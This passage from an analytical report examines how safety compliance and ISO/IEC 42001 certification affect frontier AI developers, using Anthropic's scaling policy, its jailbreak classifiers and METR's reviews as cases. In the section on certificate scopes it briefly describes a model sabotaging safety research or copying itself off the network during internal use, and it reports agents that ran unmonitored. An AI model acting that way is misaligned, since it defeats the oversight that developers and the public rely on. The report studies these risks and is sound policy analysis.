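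Regulators have some good reasons to hesitate over mutual recognition. The four agencies in GAO's 2020 study said they weren't comfortable relying solely on one another's assessments. The IRS had tried using other agencies' findings but found them unhelpful because they covered different systems. Mutual recognition works only if both regulators care about the same system and the same risk.

By March 2026 the agencies had carried out 11 of the 12 recommendations in the 2020 report, which shows that progress is possible on a small scale. Progress across the whole government has been slow, and a forum of regulators meant to improve consistency has been inactive since late 2024. The White House made streamlining a goal in March 2026 but hadn't published a plan by July.

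A company can set up a shared evidence file, as Dhiman proposes, without waiting for regulators. This raises *r* in the formula only for gathering evidence, and each assessor may still want a meeting.

A serious objection to going much further is that any mistake in a single standard is repeated everywhere the standard is used. Suppose each assessor has an even chance of approving a badly designed safety test. Three assessors working independently would all approve it one time in eight. If two of them simply accept the third's finding, all three would approve it half the time.

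Three assessors who read the same log against similar checklists will probably all miss the same weakness, so merging their visits loses little. Much of the overlap between AI instruments is of this kind, so it would be better to merge the paper reviews and use some of the time saved for a second test by a separate team with its own methods.

A shared standard also needs a clear process for reporting flaws, which Stevens and colleagues found lacking in American security standards.

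Companies and regulators can also mean different things by harmonisation. All four respondents from the communications sector told ONCD that they wanted agencies to build on NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework, which they praised for its flexibility. One of them, Verizon, admitted that using the framework doesn't guarantee any particular level of security, and suggested that the government ensure a minimum level of implementation. Replacing ten specific rules with one flexible framework would reduce paperwork, but it could also remove requirements whose effectiveness made them inconvenient for companies.

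Removing stale requirements carries a similar risk. Rae and colleagues suggest asking whether an activity contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. An expiry date would help, since somebody would have to justify keeping the requirement. But a test for a rare catastrophe may find nothing for ten years and still be worth running. Before dropping such a test, a developer could plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the test finds it.

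## Anthropic's scaling policy as a case of compliance pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary frontier safety framework, not a certificate. But for more than two years, staff had to meet its requirements before the company could train or release certain models, so it could affect a safety team much as an outside standard would. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described in unusual detail how the policy changed people's priorities.

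Karnofsky has a stake in how people judge the policy. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. He says the views in his account are his own.

### The policy before and after February 2026

The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote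 let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed most of this.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic required them of itself | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | It promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
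| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels | A public Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether safeguards were adequate | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall level of risk |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Its main argument for the change, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

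The company has since revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause, and it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, redefines the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

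### Tests every three months

Anthropic itself provides the clearest example of compliance displacing safety work. The first version of its scaling policy required a full round of safety tests every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods.

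Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance at that time. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the delay had improved them. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. An auditor who checked only the dates would have caught the delay but missed the omitted techniques.

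Anthropic had an interest in loosening its own rule and gave no figures for the time involved. But it named a specific requirement and the work that suffered from it, which most complaints about American cybersecurity rules don't do.

### Protection against jailbreaks

To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers are separate models that read users' requests and the main model's replies, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached its level of protection in this area without something very like its scaling policy.

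Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy, he says, but much of the difficulty came afterwards. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that offered the models on their own platforms to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. Their help was easier to get because the goal was public and a senior official was responsible for it.

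Some of the paperwork was useful too. When Anthropic put the safeguards into use in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering information from different teams revealed the weakest points. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the next update had to explain the change. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, writing the report seems to have made the safety work easier.

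Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort. The protection also had a serious lapse. According to a commentary on the company's second Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The policy got people to build the safeguard but did not guarantee that anyone would notice when part of it stopped working.

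### Security work

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky says it led the company to build security capacity faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. One major project limited how quickly data could leave the company's network, which would slow down a thief because weights are very large files.

He considers the extra capacity a clear gain and the data limits a reasonable bet. But he worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. If so, one kind of security work displaced another, even though the total grew.

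Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard without the data limits. Version 2.2 settled part of the disagreement in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of users was a bigger danger than theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic declared the standard met in the same month, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the deadline had influenced the argument.

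### The next tier

The policy's next levels were vague, but staff understood them to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted a report by the research organisation RAND that called the report's highest security level "currently not possible".

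Work on the next tier therefore lacked the urgency of the earlier push. According to Karnofsky, staff could either pursue long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable than the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. Deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, with little obvious public benefit if its competitors carried on. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but these decisions were becoming matters of opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but said that this took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the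 model.

This third case is only partly about displacement. The long shots might have taken staff time from better safety work, but the main conflict was between a safety requirement and the speed of development. Karnofsky calls the goal unachievable because he thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down alone. Someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down could argue that the rule was about to work as intended.

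### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that a forcing rule, one that makes a company act sooner than it otherwise would, works best when its goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial, in his sense, if it still looks like a good use of effort when circumstances change.

| Target | Ambitious | Achievable | Robustly beneficial | Result, by his account |
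|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Unclear | Much better protection |
| ASL-3 security, including skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Unclear | More capacity, but perhaps neglect of ordinary security |
| ASL-3 security, without skilled insiders | Not very | Yes | Unclear | The same, since staff held both views at once |
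| Resist government-backed attackers | Yes | Not without something like a pause | Not for one company acting alone, in his view | Little focus, and pressure on risk assessments |

The cases fit the rule fairly well, but he derived the rule from them, so they can't also be an independent test of it. Even his success story clearly meets only two of the conditions. He asks whether moderate protection on many topics would have been better than strong protection on a few. It seems an ambitious, achievable target is enough to get people working, while the third condition determines whether they work on the right thing.

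It is also hard to know in advance which targets are achievable. Karnofsky supported the original targets partly because he expected companies to object to any they couldn't meet, and partly because some that seemed impossible might turn out to be possible. A company allowed to choose achievable targets for itself may choose ones that are too easy.

The new Roadmap has produced examples of both kinds. One goal was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported success within six weeks of version 3.0, but the goal only required it to start them. A harder goal was for an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had only "moderate confidence" of meeting this goal by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. A target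 can apparently drive difficult work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, thought that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had relied on this when deciding where to work or whom to support. Karnofsky replied that he had never presented a pause by a single company as the aim, and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on such a promise. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

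The critics' argument about enforcement bears more directly on compliance. They expected the embarrassment of breaking the rules, and the prospect of having to stop, to make the company follow them. If a company can drop a rule once it becomes burdensome, they argued, the rule will constrain it only when it would have behaved well anyway. Several of them still thought it better to announce the change than to ignore the rule later. Some also pointed out that the company's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain enormously from its sale of shares.

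The critics are right that discomfort alone doesn't show that a rule is bad, but distorted risk assessments do real harm because they hide information that everyone else depends on. One way to reduce the pressure to distort them is to make an honest answer less damaging to the company, as version 3.0 does. The other is to give the decision to someone who wouldn't suffer the consequences. Karnofsky's experience is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that the first solution is better.

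### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI. At first they disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

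They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that most of the new system relies on self-reporting. Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers extremely capable models and omits a lot of important information. They suggested, among other things, that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. This would address displacement directly, because Anthropic could no longer quietly move people from those goals to new compliance tasks.

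Outside review has already mattered. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Removing the threat of a pause had not been enough to produce a convincing assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

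### The threshold and the delay in November

Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Karnofsky had feared that such a finding would force Anthropic to stop or slow down under the old policy. Under the new one, it mainly triggers security, monitoring and testing projects, along with outside review.

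We'd expect this announcement if making the consequences of an honest answer less serious made the company more willing to give one. But METR had just published its review, and a company about to sell shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose such things. The definition of the threshold had also changed several times. Any of these could explain the announcement.

Anthropic did slow down on 30 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary. So Anthropic accepted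 a delay even after dropping its commitment to pause, but because the delay was voluntary, it can also decide for itself when the work is good enough to resume.

### What an insider's account can establish

Karnofsky saw decisions that outsiders could not, and some of what he says is awkward for Anthropic, his employer. He admits that the company may have neglected ordinary security and that commercial consequences weighed on its risk assessments. These admissions make it quite believable that a formal safety rule can shift staff effort both towards useful work and away from it.

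They also helped his case, since he was explaining why the company should replace the old policy. Colleagues who wanted to keep it might remember the same events differently. He gives no figures for hours or staff, so we can't use the budget formula to calculate whether substantive safety work rose or fell overall. We also can't tell what would have happened without the policy. The people who worked on data limits might have fixed small security problems instead, or the company might never have hired them.

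The pressure he describes also came from rules that Anthropic had written for itself and linked to its ability to develop new models. Losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not threaten a developer's ability to do so, which makes his third case a poor guide to the effects of certification. The three-month testing rule is a closer comparison, because any standard can set a deadline that leaves too little time for good work. Anthropic took about a year to correct that rule, and Karnofsky needed another year to get version 3.0 adopted after first proposing it. A developer that found a similar fault in a law or an international standard would also have to persuade many people outside the company.

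## Whether certificates have changed frontier AI developers

Several of the largest AI developers have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates since 2024. Any effect on these companies depends first on which parts of each one the certificates cover.

### Who holds a certificate

The Chinese certifier CQC awarded the earliest known certificate at a large model developer to Alibaba Cloud on 28 August 2024, but its announcement did not give the scope (CQC, 2024). Amazon's certificate followed in November and covers four services, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* names Schellman as the certifier. Manfra (2024) announced Google's certificate on 18 December in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives the scope but not the certifier.

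Microsoft has announced two certificates, both from the certifier Mastermind. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the first in March. Microsoft (2025) announced the second in July, for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Anthropic's help page about its commercial products and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) both list the certificate, but neither gives its scope.

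OpenAI's web pages seem inconsistent about whether it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists the audited frameworks that cover each product, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't mention the standard either. But OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system under the standard and shows a badge marked "ISO 42001 Certified". StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), part of a site that tracks such credentials, recorded the certificate on 10 June, and CEPA also counts OpenAI as a holder.

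OpenAI very probably holds the certificate. The July table isn't evidence either way, because it has no column for that certificate. Its only columns are for SOC 2, two ISO standards on security and privacy, and some government programmes. A blank cell in one of those columns would mean that the framework doesn't cover a product.

| Company | Certified since | Certifier | Published scope |
|---|---|---|---|
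| Alibaba Cloud | August 2024 | CQC | None given |
| Amazon | November 2024 | Schellman | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | None given, but listed for commercial products |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, later also Copilot Studio |
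| Microsoft (Azure) | July 2025 | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | June 2026 or earlier | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral | No known certificate | – | – |

xAI, SpaceX's AI business, does use the standard. xAI (2026) names ISO/IEC 42001 in its safety framework as one of the standards it considers at annual reviews. That isn't certification, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a questionnaire about security controls, not an audit. Mistral AI claims SOC 2 and the ISO standards for security and privacy. Meta is not on CEPA's list of holders. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax don't appear to advertise a certificate, although a company can hold one quietly, as some Finnish firms did with ISO/IEC 27001.

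### How far the scopes reach

Most of the published scopes are lists of products that customers can buy. Through Bedrock and Foundry Models, Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models that other companies trained. An auditor can check how Amazon or Microsoft selects and monitors those models, but has no reason to visit the developers' laboratories. A customer could therefore buy a model through a certified service even if no ISO auditor had examined how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

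The scope of Google's certificate lists the Gemini app but not Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models. The auditor may still have looked at some of DeepMind's work, because a scope has to include all significant processes. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work, if any, the auditor examined.

OpenAI's wording is broader and includes models as well as products. It covers the company as an "AI producer", ISO's term for an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products. This probably includes at least part of training. IBM, which develops smaller models for businesses, has a certificate tied to its Granite model family, so a developer can choose a scope that centres on a model.

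None of the published scopes mentions research or a company's internal use of unreleased models. This is a serious gap because a developer may let a new model write code and run experiments on the company's network for months before releasing it. A model that tried to sabotage safety research or copy itself elsewhere would have its best opportunity during that period, which a certificate limited to products for sale would not cover.

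### What the standard requires for severe risks

A wider scope would help only if the standard required the right practices. Most standards for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate frontier models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with practices that matter for severe risks. "Optional" means a company can leave the measure out if its own risk assessment doesn't show a need for it.

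| Practice | Status in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Considering foreseeable misuse | Required | How to look for it, and how hard |
| Correcting faults in the management system | Required | How to correct them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Optional, as part of verification and validation | Whether to test for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and which result is unacceptable |
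| Security of model weights | Optional, with no control specific to weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| A plan for telling users about incidents | Optional | What to report and when |
| Limits on internal use of unreleased models | Absent | Whether internal use is in scope at all |
| Conditions for halting training or release | Absent | Everything, although a manager must accept the remaining risk |

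ISO 42001 applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. LRQA's *ISO 42001 认证合规性检查表* (2025), a certifier's checklist in Chinese, has a separate heading for controls on use. A developer that put its internal models in scope would have to assess their effects, but it could still give them as much access and freedom as its own criteria allowed.

Even the required misuse assessment is less reliable than it appears. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools the models can use. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

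Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in this field by cause. Some exist because experts don't yet agree on the science, some because frontier practice clashes with established risk management, and some because companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Auditors are best suited to the third kind of problem, since they can't settle a dispute among experts.

### What changed after certification

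EY, the consulting firm that helped Microsoft prepare for certification, comes closest to claiming that certification changed one of these companies. Its case study, *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, describes the standard as a "catalyst" and mentions new initiatives on training, tools for staff and regular checks of controls. But most of the case study is about what Microsoft was already doing. Microsoft's teams assessed the impact of new features, simulated attacks before release, filtered harmful content and monitored the product in use. The case study doesn't mention any dangerous gap that certification closed, although EY sells help with certification and had good reason to mention one if Microsoft allowed it.

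Google's case looks even more like selection. Google Cloud quotes an assessor from the firm Coalfire who said it was "immediately apparent" that Google had worked on responsible AI for a long time. He exaggerated a little by dating Google's AI principles back more than a decade, but the company did publish them in 2018, years before it received the certificate.

The changes Microsoft made between audits are better candidates for an effect of certification. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the company merged some review steps, introduced a structured way of identifying harms before release, and sent higher-impact features to more senior reviewers. Microsoft also brought a third product, Copilot Studio, into the certified system. The new method of identifying harms could be substantive safety work if it reveals problems that engineers used to miss.

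The 2026 audit can't have prompted these changes, because the auditor recorded no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. Microsoft may have made them to prepare for the audit. It had also begun to offer Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, which would have been a good reason to reorganise its reviews even without a certificate.

Amazon's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, also had no findings. Clean audits could mean that these companies are well run, that they fixed their problems before the auditors arrived, or that the auditors weren't very demanding. No frontier developer seems to have published an example of a fault that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor found and the developer then fixed.

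In its Transparency Hub, a summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2025) presents certification as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Certification comes last in a list of nine techniques for assessing risk, after tests for dangerous capabilities, work with outside experts and attempts to break the models' safeguards. The standard doesn't require an auditor to judge the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy, though a reader could easily think that the auditor had endorsed them. The scaling policy predates the certificate by 16 months.

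According to the same document, a compliance team at Anthropic works on certifications. This suggests that specialists handle much of the paperwork, so certification displaces less safety work there than it otherwise might. The specialists presumably still need some of the testers' time, but the company has published no figures on how much.

Certification also didn't prevent serious lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, about a year and a half after it announced its certificate. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and unrestricted. In another, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The certificate may not have covered either activity. If so, the lapses are evidence that it left out important work, not that the auditor did a bad job.

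### Safety and transparency scores

Two outside scorecards allow a rough comparison of developers before and after certification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on severe risks, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Numbers in brackets are grade points, where a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3.

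| Company | Safety, December 2024 | Safety, December 2025 | Transparency, May 2024 | Transparency, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | 51 | 46 |
| Google | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | – | – | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.17) | – | 14 |
| Mistral | – | – | 55 | 18 |
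| Alibaba | – | D− (0.98) | – | 26 |

Anthropic and Google raised their safety scores by an average of 0.54 points in the year after they became certified. Meta and xAI, which had no known certificate, gained 0.44. A simple difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of certification would therefore be 0.1 points, a third of the step from C to C+.

Even that small estimate depends on OpenAI's certification date, which is unknown. The date matters because OpenAI's score rose by 0.99, more than any other company's. If OpenAI was certified in early 2025, the estimate rises to 0.25. If it was certified only in 2026, it belongs in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to −0.09, which would make certification appear harmful.

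The transparency scores give a much larger estimate of certification's effect, 29 points, which is hard to believe because the standard requires companies to publish very little. Scores fell by an average of about 4 points at the certified companies (Anthropic, Google and Amazon) and by 33 at the uncertified ones (Meta and Mistral). Some of that difference could arise because Meta and Mistral started with higher scores and the researchers changed many of their questions between editions.

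Chance is also difficult to rule out with only five companies. If certificates had no effect and were distributed at random, there would still be a one in ten chance that the three certified companies had the three smallest falls, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five.

The larger problem is that the companies chose whether and when to apply. Those that became certified already differed from those that didn't, and several were certified in the same year as the EU code and SB 53, which could also have affected their safety work. The scorecards also partly reward publication, so a company can improve its grade by describing its safety work better. Alibaba Cloud had the earliest certificate and the lowest safety grade of the eight companies in the December 2025 index. This shows that a certificate and a good grade measure different things. The index didn't grade Alibaba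 in 2024, so there is no earlier grade to compare.

### METR's reviews compared with an audit

Anthropic has also let METR examine some of its safety claims in depth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tested the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

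METR published its two most revealing reports a year later. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* assessed how much faster the company's models were improving.

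| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the management system meet the standard? | Is the risk from misaligned models as low as Anthropic claims? | Has progress sped up, and is AI the reason? |
| Access | Interviews and a sample of records | Anthropic's report and non-public examples | Internal data on AI progress |
| Finding | Conformity, with any faults kept confidential | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Improvement on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before |
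| Published | The certificate's validity and scope | The reasoning, without some examples | The conclusions, without most of the best evidence |

The October review raised concerns that an ISO auditor could miss while passing a complete, approved risk assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the same safeguards could be inadequate for a more capable model. METR also described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

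METR's reviews have also had visible effects. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering Anthropic's report of 11 February and the other covering a revised draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of the section on automated research and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Changes to documents don't by themselves make a model safer, but these provide a public record of a company's response to outside criticism, which ISO/IEC 42001 audits have not done.

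The reviews have limits. METR warned in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic also decides what METR may see and publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of progress, arguing that this evidence could help other developers go faster. In the October review, examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

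A certifier checks a fixed set of requirements every year, whether or not the company has an interesting claim to test, which is an advantage over an occasional review. But for severe risks, METR's question is much closer to what outsiders need to know.

### Other explanations for recent changes

Customer demand explains the certificates well. The certificates mostly cover products sold to businesses, and Microsoft and Google both tell customers that certification will support the customers' own compliance. A company that buys an office assistant has much less reason to ask for a report on whether an unreleased model might sabotage research.

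*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first sabotage report, describes the work as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's scaling policy. Although Anthropic already held a certificate, METR's first review therefore came about because of a policy the company had written for itself.

Developers published many of the new frameworks because of SB 53 and the EU code. xAI has no known certificate, yet its framework borrows terms from the EU code. If certified and uncertified developers produce similar documents soon after the same laws arrive, the laws are a more likely cause than certification.

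Competition can weaken or strengthen a developer's safety practices. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and when it withheld evidence from METR's November assessment. But a developer may publish a safety report because a rival has published one and customers or journalists have started to compare them.

Incidents can also prompt outside scrutiny. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident alone is enough to explain why outsiders wanted to investigate.

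If certification were the main cause of changes at developers, we would expect those changes to cluster around audit dates and inside the certified scope. Microsoft's new way of identifying harms fits that pattern. Sabotage reports, research on automated AI development and reviews of internal monitoring mostly don't, so laws and company policies explain them better.

### What certificates could still contribute

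A certificate may be useful later even if it has changed little so far, because new rules can build on the roles and records that the standard requires. For example, a company that already keeps a dated log and has someone in charge of incidents can more easily meet SB 53's reporting deadline. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House accord will also be able to check more from records than from people's memories. Microsoft has added products to an existing system, and a frontier developer could add its internal models in the same way.

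However, a developer could keep all these records without a certificate, and many probably did. The certificate adds an outsider's approval, but for severe risks that approval mostly covers the wrong part of the company. If directors or customers take it as a judgement on dangerous capabilities, they may ask fewer questions about them. METR asked Anthropic about these capabilities and was only partly satisfied with the answers.

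For ordinary products, such as an assistant that summarises meetings, the benefits seem likely to outweigh that danger. The objection currently looks stronger for severe risks. Developers could partly answer it by extending the scope of their certificates to training and internal use and by publishing the full scope statement. Customers with enough buying power could ask for both changes at the next audit.

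### Data that would settle the question

Microsoft may be the best place to measure any effect of certification, because its products were certified at different times. Researchers could compare each product's harm reviews before and after certification, using products not yet certified as the comparison group. Comparing products within one company would remove many of the differences that make comparisons between developers unreliable. However, Microsoft might have had its best-run products certified first, which could bias the comparison, and the results would apply more to product harms than to catastrophic ones.

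To show whether certification changed how it handles severe risks, a developer would need to release records that start well before it began preparing for certification. The most useful records would cover its safety tests, its release decisions, every fault that auditors found, and the hours that testers spent on the audit. Independent experts could then rate the tests without knowing which ones came before certification. If the later tests were better at revealing dangerous behaviour, certification might deserve some credit, especially if work outside the certificate's scope didn't improve at the same time. If the documentation grew but the tests didn't improve, the money would be better spent on more testing.

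A direct experiment would be quicker. A developer could prepare realistic safety files with planted weaknesses, such as a cyberattack test that gave the model only one attempt, and give the same files to an ISO certifier and a technical evaluator. It could then compare how many weaknesses each team found and how much staff time each review took.
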